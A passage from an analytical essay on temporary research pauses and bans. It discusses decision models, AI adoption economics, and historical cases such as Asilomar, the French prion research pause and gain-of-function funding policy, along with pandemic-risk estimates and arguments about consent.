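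It is more accurate to rule out going ahead before calculating the value of each option. New information then cannot change the decision, so waiting has no value. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) draws a related distinction between harm that is irreversible because it closes off options and the loss of something different in kind from ordinary goods. Only the first is a reason to wait for information.

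### Can anyone learn during a pause?

The main difficulty for moratoria is that the paused research may be the only source of the information needed to decide. Fisher points out that postponing a decision gains nothing if the decision-maker learns nothing in the meantime. In the model, a pause with q = 0 loses 10 and leads to the same choice as before.

Biologists faced this problem in 1975 at the Asilomar conference in California, where they discussed how to resume work with recombinant DNA. One participant, Philippe Kourilsky, later described the benefits and hazards as "locked up in concentric circles of ignorance" and asked how anyone could find out the truth without experimenting.

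Researchers can sometimes study a danger without exposing anyone to it. In *Trust in Science*, Guttinger (2017) argues that a precautionary ban can be temporary only if studying a technology is clearly separate from using it. His example is the ban on using personal electronic devices on aircraft during take-off and landing. Airlines feared that signals from the devices could interfere with the plane's electronics and cause a crash, although there was little or no evidence of this. Manufacturers examined reports of suspected interference and tested for it by running aircraft without passengers through take-off and landing procedures on the ground. This research helped to end the ban without anyone having to risk a crash.

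Separating study from use was harder for recombinant DNA, because modified bacteria can escape from a laboratory and multiply. Guttinger describes the Asilomar strategy as first containing the organisms, then studying them in containment to learn whether they were dangerous. This works only if the containment holds and the experiments can answer the question. He thinks biologists met the first condition, at least in principle, but considers the second unsettled because some scientists still doubt that laboratory studies can show how modified organisms behave outside.

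Guttinger then applies the two steps to the voluntary ban that scientists proposed in 2015 on using edited human embryos, eggs or sperm to start a pregnancy. An embryo cannot survive outside the laboratory, so a rule against implanting it is enough to contain the change to its DNA. Under that rule, researchers can study whether the editing tool cuts DNA in the wrong place, because any such error happens soon after they inject the tool.

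Researchers cannot discover in the same way how a correct edit affects a person over a lifetime. The edit might change the activity of another gene, for instance, and the damage might appear only in adulthood. Experiments on mice would help, as would studying embryos beyond the usual 14-day limit, but neither would replace following an edited child to adulthood. Doing so would break the containment, and the child could not have consented.

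Guttinger concludes that the ban fails to deliver the safe path its proponents promised. This is right if they meant certainty, but partial evidence can still be valuable. Animal studies may reveal that an edit is dangerous even if they cannot prove it safe. Suppose that a pause has a 50% chance of exposing a hazard if one exists, but can never confirm safety. When the probability of harm is 5%, the pause is still worth 60, because the decision-maker would otherwise proceed and needs only a warning. When it is 15%, the value of the pause falls from 32.5 to 0, the same as a ban. One-sided evidence is therefore much more useful to people inclined to go ahead than to people who would otherwise stop.

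### Learning while a technology spreads

A pause and a ban both stop an activity entirely, but it can also proceed slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology, such as generative AI, may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. The paper's example is schools that discover students learn less with chatbots but depend on them too much to remove them.

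Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the longer a technology goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one will ever happen. If μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive if one is coming, then μ changes at the rate −λμ(1 − μ). In their main example, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, would take 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%. A sector should adopt the technology when the extra output is greater than the expected loss from a disaster, taking into account the chance that the sector will be unable to switch back.

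Adoption is therefore gradual and begins in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. The example assumes that damages would be one to five times a sector's output and that half the adopting sectors could not switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. A better technology spreads more slowly because the damage it could do grows with its capabilities, while a short delay removes only a small part of its long-run benefits. The point about short delays is much weaker for a patient who needs a treatment this year.

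No sector in this model faces a permanent ban unless the disaster happens. Because the probability of disaster keeps falling and the technology keeps improving, each sector should eventually adopt it. This supports moratoria of different lengths for different uses. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that regulators can improve on an unregulated market by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date. But the model includes only downstream harm and has nothing like W, so it cannot show that a standing ban is never justified.

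Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls learning that doesn't depend on adoption "lab learning" and asks what happens if harms show up only when the technology is in use.

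Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 5 in each. Regulators give the second period 90% of the weight of the first. If they cannot learn whether the technology is harmful, adopting it is worthwhile only when the probability of harm is below 20%. If full use in the first period would reveal any harm, and they could then withdraw the technology, adopting it is worthwhile up to a probability of about 32%. Between these two thresholds, they accept an expected loss in the first period because they can keep the technology in the second if it proves safe.

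Gans compares how fast regulators should allow adoption at the start with how fast they should allow it if no learning were possible. An optimist here expects the benefits to exceed the damage, and a pessimist expects the reverse.

| Source of learning | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Faster | Slower for an optimist; may be faster for a pessimist |
| Laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

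The case for delay is strongest when adoption is irreversible and laboratory tests can show whether the technology is harmful. Gans thinks these tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave in much the same way in use as in the laboratory. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a test of a social media algorithm may show no short-term problem, even though wide use changes how people behave. This is one reason people disagree about what could be learned from a pause in AI development.

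Limited trials are a compromise between laboratory tests and general release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer who can release an AI system to a small group before deciding whether to release it to everyone. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example. In their model, the developer bears only part of the harm and tends to be too optimistic, so it releases some systems that society would be better off without. They recommend that the regulator decide whether a trial is necessary, then use the results to allow a wider release or withdraw the system. When a trial is required, general release is paused until the regulator, rather than the developer, makes that decision.

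Guerreiro and colleagues give the future no weight when release is irreversible, so in their model nobody would run a trial to inform later decisions. In Gans's model, a small irreversible trial can still be worthwhile, because he assumes that the damage is limited to the share of people who have adopted the technology. That assumption is reasonable for a teaching tool, where a trial might permanently harm the education of a hundred pupils but its results would warn every other school. If a modified virus escaped from a small experiment, though, the harm could spread far beyond the participants.

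## How have temporary research pauses ended?

In 1974 biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments, and they ended the pause about seven months later at the Asilomar conference. Clark (2025) notes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that people have asked whether gene editing and artificial intelligence each mark "another Asilomar moment". Other pauses have lasted much longer, and two American ones ended only after a change of government.

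### The Berg letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan from Berg's student and telephoned Berg to object. Biologists used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, to copy DNA, so an escaped strain might carry the virus's genes into people. In 1973 participants at a scientific meeting voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks of the new techniques. The academy appointed a panel chaired by Berg.

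The panel replied with an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 was building new plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, if they might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins that those strains lacked. Type 2 was linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria or to DNA from other viruses. The panel did not ask scientists to stop putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but it warned them to think carefully first, because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses.

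The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or had found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The panel asked the director of the NIH to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year. It admitted that nobody had demonstrated any risk, and that the pause might mean some worthwhile experiments never took place. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that all scientists observed the voluntary pause, although many were unhappy about it.

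### The vote at Asilomar

About 150 people, most of them leading molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975. On the second day James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had changed in six months.

The recombinant DNA pause ended because scientists thought they could stop the organisms spreading, even though they knew little more about the hazards than when it began. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, conceded that evaluating the hazards had "proved to be extremely difficult". But the conference participants had become more confident about containment. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, led a session on using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory.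 By the next morning, some of the researchers had designed a safer virus on paper.

On the last morning Brenner asked for a vote on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority agreed. Fredrickson puts the votes against the final statement at four or five. Watson and Stanley Cohen were among the opponents, and Cohen refused to support a text he had not seen. The group Science for the People had written to ask that the moratorium continue until the public had more say, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

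The statement's main principle was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It set out four levels.

| Level | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
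| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria and carriers |
| High | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened organisms |

More thoroughly weakened bacteria could justify simpler laboratory buildings. Berg and colleagues described the risk ratings as interim and said scientists would raise or lower them with experience.

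Researchers could resume work on animal viruses under moderate containment, and could make human pathogens resistant to more drugs under moderate or high containment. But the conference continued to defer the copying of toxin genes and of DNA from highly dangerous organisms, as well as experiments that used more than ten litres of culture and might make harmful products. These deferrals could also end if containment improved, since they were based on the containment available at the time.

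### How the guidelines were relaxed

The NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines, which governed its own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). Other federal agencies later applied them to the research they funded, and most companies followed them voluntarily.

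Donald Fredrickson, who had become director of the NIH a few months after Asilomar, thought the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months, but revising them took two and a half years. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson partly blames the NIH for the delay, because it had promised frequent revisions without creating a procedure for making them. The guidelines had also been drafted with advice from too few experts on infection, who would have known how unlikely it was that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could cause an epidemic. Meanwhile, opponents of the research went to court, and members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate it. Some proposals would have stopped all such research until a risk assessment was complete.

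The revised guidelines, which took effect in January 1979, exempted many experiments and reduced the containment required for others. They also let anyone propose further changes, which the committee would discuss in public and the director would accept or reject. Fredrickson wrote that the new provisions allowed for the rules' "eventual elimination when the need passes".

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the changes that followed. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the containment requirements for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies. It relaxed them again that November, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 from the guidelines. The committee then considered making the guidelines entirely voluntary but decided against it, and the April 1982 version remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Two months later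 the committee declined to add a ban on making biological weapons with recombinant DNA, because a treaty already covered such weapons.

The NIH made no substantial change to its rules in the thirty months before it had a procedure for revising them, and loosened them three times in the thirty months afterwards. The procedure probably helped, but by then the evidence about E. coli K-12 had also improved, and Congress had lost interest in legislation.

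In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health, and that most of the work was no longer regulated. They had helped to organise the pause, so they had a reason to present it favourably, but the safety record does not depend on their opinion. Containment might explain the record, but this is less likely for K-12, because researchers continued to use it safely after the exemption. The hazard was probably very small from the start.

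### Reassessments in 2025

The absence of accidents does not prove the pause was a mistake, because nobody had good evidence of safety in 1974 and a seven-month delay was minor compared with the harm scientists feared. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) judge the original fears to have been "greatly overstated" but still consider the episode a remarkable success, partly because the guidelines changed as people learned more.

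Luis Campos, a historian who helped to organise a fiftieth-anniversary conference at Asilomar, described three competing accounts of the 1975 meeting. In one, it was a model of responsible self-government; in another, it needlessly disrupted science; and in the third, it was an elitist attempt to escape outside regulation.

Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, gives some support to the last of these, writing that participants eventually accepted restrictions because they feared the federal government would impose harsher ones. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich. The pause dealt with accidents but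 not deliberate misuse, and the meeting left out biological weapons, although the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme involving members of its delegation.

It is harder to argue that industry was needlessly disrupted. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) found that the local rules towns around Boston adopted after the controversy enabled commercial biotechnology to operate there. The area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

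The 1975 agreement may be hard to repeat. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public (2025) that "a very tiny number of people" did such work in 1975, but that the tools are now cheap and widespread. The question in 1975 was also unusually narrow. Cobb points out that the first meeting had one limited aim, which a vote could settle.

About 300 people attended the anniversary conference and discussed topics from artificial intelligence to synthetic cells. They published 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only 10% of participants. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts these requests to other people with scientists' 1975 promise about their own work. The NIH could turn that promise into rules, but the people who signed the entreaties made no commitments of their own.

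### The French prion pause

Prions are misfolded proteins that cause fatal brain diseases. In 2010 Émilie Jaumain, a 24-year-old who worked at a French agricultural research institute now called INRAE, pricked her thumb through two pairs of gloves while cleaning equipment used to store the brains of mice from prion experiments. Her symptoms began in 2017, and she died in 2019 of variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease. In July 2021 doctors diagnosed Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease in a retired laboratory worker. In response, five public research institutions suspended their prion research for three months to investigate whether the second case had come from laboratory work and whether their precautions were adequate.

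INRAE partly resumed its research in September 2022, fourteen months after the pause began, while other institutes kept their pauses in place. The original end date was therefore only the first point at which the institutions could extend the pause.

Jaumain's symptoms took about seven years to appear, so no investigation lasting a few months could have shown that every other worker was safe. Such an investigation could only improve precautions, as Asilomar had. Some laboratories had already switched to plastic scalpels after her diagnosis. A government inspection in 2020 found that French laboratories were following the safety rules but had had at least 17 accidents in the previous decade. French newspapers later reported that Jaumain's laboratory had largely ignored the inspectors' recommendations. The resumption of work is therefore weak evidence that the problem had been solved, especially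 because INRAE was judging its own safety.

### Pauses that went on

In 1988 the US health department stopped funding research that transplanted tissue from aborted fetuses into patients, which doctors hoped would help people with Parkinson's disease. An expert panel that the department consulted found the research acceptable, provided that a woman's decision to have an abortion was kept separate from any decision to donate tissue. In 1989 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, extended the halt indefinitely anyway, arguing that the research would lead to more abortions. President Bill Clinton lifted the halt in January 1993, two days after taking office.

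A trial period might have tested Sullivan's prediction. But many opponents thought that abortion was wrong and that using the tissue made researchers complicit in it, regardless of any effect on the number of abortions, so the panel's safeguards could not satisfy them. The panel also had no power to restart funding, so its report did not end the pause.

The halt in federal funding for in vitro fertilisation (IVF) research lasted even longer. It began in 1980, when the government let the Ethics Advisory Board lapse. The board had concluded in 1979 that such research could be ethically acceptable. Over the next decade private clinics helped thousands of patients to have children, but funding did not resume because there was nobody to review this evidence. Congress removed the requirement for the board's approval in 1993. Since 1996 it has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys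 human embryos, renewing the ban every year, so much of the work that stalled without the board is now explicitly excluded from funding.

In April 2002, a government committee of the Navajo Nation, the largest Native American tribe in the United States, stopped genetic research within the Nation's jurisdiction until the Navajo Nation Council amended the tribe's research code. In *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, Claw, Dundas and colleagues (2021) attribute the moratorium to distrust from past exploitation, a shortage of expertise and the lack of a policy on genetics. There was little public discussion of it for the next fifteen years. After a workshop in 2017, two committees of the Nation's government approved a working group to re-examine the moratorium and draft a policy. The moratorium was still in force at the end of 2021, when tribal leaders were exploring whether to lift it.

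Claw and colleagues surveyed 690 Navajo people in 2018 and 2019. Only 25% said they had known about the moratorium. When asked whether to lift it, 36% said yes, 18% said no and 46% were unsure. More than 80% considered benefits to the tribe and protections for shared data important in any future policy, and 71% said the same of having Navajo researchers. People who already knew about the moratorium were more likely to support lifting it, but they also tended to be better educated, so knowing about it may not explain their support. The researchers recruited respondents largely at public events and on house visits, and women and people living on Navajo land were overrepresented.

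The reasons for the Navajo pause still seemed to hold at the end of 2021. The main one was the lack of a policy, and the Nation still had none. The risk of misuse was also real. Members of the neighbouring Havasupai Tribe gave DNA for diabetes research and later learned that scientists had used it to study schizophrenia and human migration.

The Navajo case suggests that a wrong done to research subjects does not always call for a standing ban. No discovery about genes could make it acceptable to use people's samples without permission, but the Nation can create a body that grants or refuses permission and checks how researchers use the samples. A pause can therefore have a condition for ending it even when the harm comes from the way the research is done. The rule against experimenting on people without consent would still be permanent, and the Nation has paused research while it works out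 how to apply that rule to a whole community.

### Evidence and authority

Pauses seem to end as planned when the objection can be met with evidence or better safeguards, and somebody has the authority to accept them. The recombinant DNA pause fits this pattern, as does the American pause on enhancing viruses, which ended in 2017 when the government adopted a new review policy. By contrast, the IVF halt had no reviewing body, and the panel that examined the fetal tissue halt had no authority over it.

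The fetal tissue halt ended because voters elected a president who rejected the objection, and Congress ended the IVF halt by abolishing the review. A pause can end without anyone answering the concern behind it, and people who still hold that concern may try to restore the restriction, as they did with embryo research.

A simpler possible explanation for the pattern is that pauses end quickly when the people who want to resume work control the decision. The scientists at Asilomar were giving up their own experiments and could vote to restart them, while opponents of abortion controlled the fetal tissue halt. This explains the difference in length about as well as the evidence does. It doesn't fully explain Asilomar, since the participants kept the most dangerous experiments on hold, but it is a reason to ask who would decide when to end any new pause, including the one on advanced AI in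 Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill.

The cases are too few to separate these explanations. Most are American, and historians remember Asilomar partly because it worked. Short pauses inside a single laboratory may leave no public record, and a pause that never ends may come to be called a ban. It is also easier to say in hindsight that evidence could answer an objection.

| Pause | Harm feared | Scope | Exit condition | Length | Ending |
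|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Escape of dangerous organisms | Two types of experiment, worldwide | Better knowledge of the hazards or ways to stop their spread | 7 months | Scientists voted to resume most work under containment |
| French prion research | Fatal infection of laboratory workers | Five public institutions | Three-month term, later extended | 14 months at INRAE | INRAE partly resumed work; other institutes continued the pause |
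| Fetal tissue transplantation | More abortions, and complicity in them | US federal funding | Advice from a panel at first, then none | Nearly 5 years | A new president lifted it |
| IVF research | Wrongs to embryos | US federal funding | Review by an ethics board | 13 years | Congress removed the need for review |
| Navajo genetic research | Exploitation and misuse of samples | Research under Navajo jurisdiction | Amendment of the tribe's research code | More than 19 years by the end of 2021 | Still in force at that date |

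## May research endanger people who never agreed to it?

Some virologists make viruses more contagious to learn how a pandemic might start. Their experiments have no human subjects whose consent is needed, but an escaped virus could kill people on other continents who have never heard of the laboratory. The danger comes from the research itself, like harm in the act, but it is uncertain, like downstream harm, and nearly all such experiments hurt no one.

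This work is usually called gain-of-function research, but that term covers more than the research in dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) applies "gain of function" to any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Critics object mainly to the creation of potential pandemic pathogens, which are new microbes likely to be dangerous to people and to spread easily between them.

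### From the ferret studies to a funding ban

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Teams led by the virologists Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. Each team created a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model of human influenza. The bioethicist Michael Selgelid (2016) recounts in *Gain-of-Function Research* that a US advisory board first recommended publishing the findings without the detailed methods, fearing that someone would use them to make a weapon. The board later approved revised papers in full, and they appeared in 2012.

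That January, influenza researchers had agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* describes the halt as a time of heated argument. According to Selgelid, it lasted until February 2013. The US health department then adopted a rule that it would fund H5N1 studies of this kind only if no feasible, safer method could answer the same scientific question.

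In 2014, after mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories, the US government paused federal funding for work that enhances influenza, SARS or MERS viruses. The pause initially affected 18 of the more than 250 active NIH projects with those viruses in their titles. In 2017 the government replaced it with a review of individual proposals. The COVID-19 pandemic revived the dispute over such work but did not settle it. Imperiale and Casadevall (2020), in *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, thought the pandemic had supported some arguments on both sides.

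In May 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that again suspended federally funded research of this kind, under a broader definition. According to an NIH notice quoted by the University of Maine, the agency ended its support for such work in "countries of concern" and places with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest until a new policy took effect. The order set deadlines for that policy, but Reason (2025) reported in September that they had passed without a new policy.

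The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released on 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The definition covers work with any biological agent if the work could seriously harm society and aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making the agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct pathogen. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026), the NIH director, called the policy the first "explicit prohibition" on such research.

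The prohibition is a standing ban because it has no end date or exit condition, but it applies only to federal money. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would take new legislation. Universities that receive federal life-science funding must report any such private work each year, and they can lose that funding for up to five years if they break the rules.

A moratorium continues alongside the ban. NIH's notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps the projects it had already flagged paused until agencies have issued guidance and set up an independent review body, which can then decide which projects fall outside the prohibited category. A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), puts the number of flagged projects at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running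 list of regulatory changes, still listed the flagged research as paused in mid-November 2026.

### How likely is an accidental pandemic?

The best-known estimate comes from two supporters of the 2014 pause, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security specialist Thomas Inglesby. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, calculated the average number of deaths to expect from one laboratory working on contagious, deadly influenza for one year:

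expected deaths = chance of an accidental infection × chance that it spreads widely × share of the world infected × world population × share of the infected who die

They took the world population as 7 billion and used these figures for the rest.

| Quantity | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accidental infection per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4 infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years in the United States |
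| Chance that the infection spreads widely | 5% | 60% | Simple models of outbreaks |
| Share of the world infected | 24% | 38% | Past influenza pandemics |
| Share of the infected who die | 1% | 60% | A greatly weakened H5N1; H5N1 as it affects people now |

Multiplying the chance of an infection by the chance that it spreads gives a 0.01% to 0.1% risk of a pandemic per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, and they put the expected deaths at 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory-year. The 2 million figure looks like a mistake, because their inputs give a minimum of about 17 million, and only that larger number is consistent with 2,000 expected deaths.

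They also used a different accident record, from laboratories at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. Workers there had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours, or about one for every hundred years of full-time work. On that basis, each full-time worker would cause between 10,000 and more than 10 million deaths a year on average.

These are averages. Nobody would die in almost every laboratory-year, but millions would die in a very rare one. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how deadly a new strain would be. Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that their estimate might be too high because most of this work takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It might also be too low, because some countries have weaker safety standards and the calculation counts only deaths.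 The calculation also excludes theft and deliberate misuse.

The risk grows with the number of laboratories. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, calculated that ten laboratories working for ten years would have nearly a 20% chance of at least one accidental infection. If one infection in ten spread widely, the whole programme would have about a 2% chance of starting a pandemic. They also cite the H1N1 influenza strain that began circulating in 1977, which is thought to have come from a laboratory accident.

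Fouchier started from the same data and reached a much lower figure. Selgelid reports that Fouchier estimated his kind of research would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. He based this on the precautions at his own laboratory, where staff work in pairs when handling animals, do all experiments inside closed cabinets, and have all been vaccinated against H5N1 (Fouchier 2015, *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*).

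Fouchier's estimate therefore applies to one unusually careful laboratory, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's applies to an average one. Selgelid points out that even if Fouchier is right about his own work, other scientists may repeat it in less safe laboratories. A government deciding whether to fund a whole line of research needs to consider those laboratories too.

Another disagreement is about how to interpret a clean record. American laboratories working with the most tightly regulated microbes reported no accidental infections with viruses between 2004 and 2010, which might suggest that the 0.2% figure is too high for influenza. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, answered that a record of no infections is compatible with any rate from zero up to 3 divided by the number of laboratory-years observed. This standard statistical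 rule follows because, if the true rate is r, the chance of no infections in N laboratory-years is about e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN reaches 3. For 2,044 laboratory-years, the upper limit is about 0.15%, not much lower than 0.2%. Laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan have also had accidental infections, and many cases go unreported.

No safety record could directly confirm Fouchier's estimate of one pandemic in 33 billion years, so the figure has to rest on judgements about how much each precaution helps and whether several could fail together, as they might if a worker ignored the rules. If there were only one chance in a thousand that his analysis is badly wrong and that the lowest estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby is right, the risk would be about one pandemic in 10 million years, over three thousand times higher than he calculated. That risk is still small,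 and much smaller than his critics fear, but almost all of it comes from the possibility that his analysis is wrong.

### If nobody consented, is the research forbidden?

The argument for permanently banning experiments on people without their consent seems to apply to this research too, because virologists cannot ask everyone on Earth to accept the danger, and no discovery will change that.

A rule against endangering people without their consent would also ban driving, because every driver puts pedestrians at some risk of death without asking them. Selgelid, following the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, observes that human life would come to a standstill if people could never impose risks on one another without explicit consent. Lack of consent alone therefore cannot make research wrong.

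The comparison with human experiments is also weaker than it looks. A doctor who secretly tests a drug on a patient uses her as a means to the result. A virologist doesn't need anything from the people outside the laboratory, and the experiment goes to plan only if none of them catches the virus. Whether the virologist wrongs them depends on how large the risk is and whether there is a good enough reason for it, and new evidence can change our judgment of both.

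Driving may be acceptable when the virus experiments are not, because the experiments could do much more severe harm. At the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, a year of this work in one laboratory gives each person about a one in 3.5 million chance of dying. Taken alone, that is the kind of risk people accept from their neighbours. But road deaths happen separately, and a city can redesign a dangerous junction after the first crash. A pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone could learn from it.

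Selgelid discusses a principle from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that would rule out actions with a more than remote chance of catastrophe. Applying it requires thresholds for how bad and how likely an outcome must be. A one in 1,000 chance per laboratory-year of killing millions would exceed most people's thresholds, whereas Fouchier's figure would not. The principle also gives no clear answer if avoiding the research could lead to catastrophe too, by leaving the world less prepared for a natural pandemic.

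Selgelid illustrates this with invented numbers. Without the research, there is a 10% chance that H5N1 naturally causes a pandemic that kills 100 million people, so expected deaths are 10 million. With the research, there is a 50% chance of better control measures, which would cut deaths in a natural pandemic to 40 million. But accidents and misuse add new dangers, including a 0.06% chance of a pandemic that kills 2.5 billion. In total, expected deaths with the research are 9.66 million. The research would lower expected deaths but make a far worse outcome possible, so whether to do it depends on whether the rule is to minimize expected deaths or to avoid the worst outcome. Selgelid thinks neither rule is right in every case.

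The research's small advantage in this example depends on how likely it is to be useful. If the dangers from accidents and misuse stay the same, the research needs at least a 44% chance of producing those better controls for a natural pandemic to save as many lives as it takes. Critics of the ferret studies consider such success very unlikely.

Hansson answers the driving problem by appealing to fairness. He thinks everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override this right if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Traffic roughly meets this condition, since pedestrians also rely on buses, deliveries and ambulances. Influenza research meets it less well, because its benefits may be shared unequally. The bioethicist Alta Charo, whom Selgelid quotes, expects them to go disproportionately to wealthier people and countries,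 where access to healthcare is better. If the virus escaped, people with the weakest health systems would face the same virus with less protection.

Selgelid finds Hansson's test too strict, because a small unfairness might be worth accepting for a very large benefit. He proposes that imposing a risk is more acceptable the more fairly the system works. Under either view, governments could strengthen the case for the research by sharing vaccines and promising to compensate victims. The unfairness is a reason to pause the research until they do so, but it doesn't by itself justify a permanent ban.

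Public authorisation could partly replace individual consent. Selgelid suggests that communities could consent through democratic deliberation, and that policy should reflect how much risk citizens will accept. The microbiologist David Relman called it unethical to endanger so many people and then consult only scientists. When Trump signed the 2025 order, Bhattacharya said it meant that "the public can say 'no, don't take this risk.'"

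A vote can authorise a risk in a way that a private decision by virologists cannot, but the people who are outvoted still have not consented. The larger problem is that viruses cross borders, and American voters cannot accept a risk on behalf of Indonesians. Lipsitch and Inglesby complained in 2014 that governments usually learned about such experiments abroad when the results appeared in a journal. If foreign consent matters, ending a pause would require some international agreement as well as a national review.

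### Necessity and proportionate risk

Lipsitch and Galvani extend the rules for human subjects to bystanders in a different way. They set aside the Nuremberg Code's requirement of consent and rely on its limit on risk and its principle that an experiment should produce results that benefit society and that no other method could provide. They argue that these limits apply even more strongly to research that endangers the public. This is persuasive, because it would be strange to protect volunteers from needless risks while allowing researchers to impose the same risks on people who never volunteered.

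The argument doesn't depend on every unconsented risk being wrong, so it avoids the driving problem. It also allows exceptions. If an experiment were the only way to prevent a likely pandemic, and the risk were small enough, the same two principles would permit the experiment.

Much then depends on whether safer research could produce the same knowledge. Supporters of the ferret studies said the results would help health officials recognise dangerous viruses in nature and prepare vaccines. Lipsitch and Galvani doubted both benefits. When other scientists put mutations from the ferret work into more recent H5N1 viruses, they did not see the expected effect, because a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes. Surveillance was also slow, with most genetic sequences from bird flu viruses more than eight months old when they became public.

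Lipsitch and Galvani recommended computer modelling and studies of individual viral proteins, viruses that cannot reproduce, and strains to which people already have immunity. They also favoured work on a universal influenza vaccine, which would not require anyone to guess the next pandemic strain. They admitted that fully understanding how influenza spreads would eventually require studying whole viruses.

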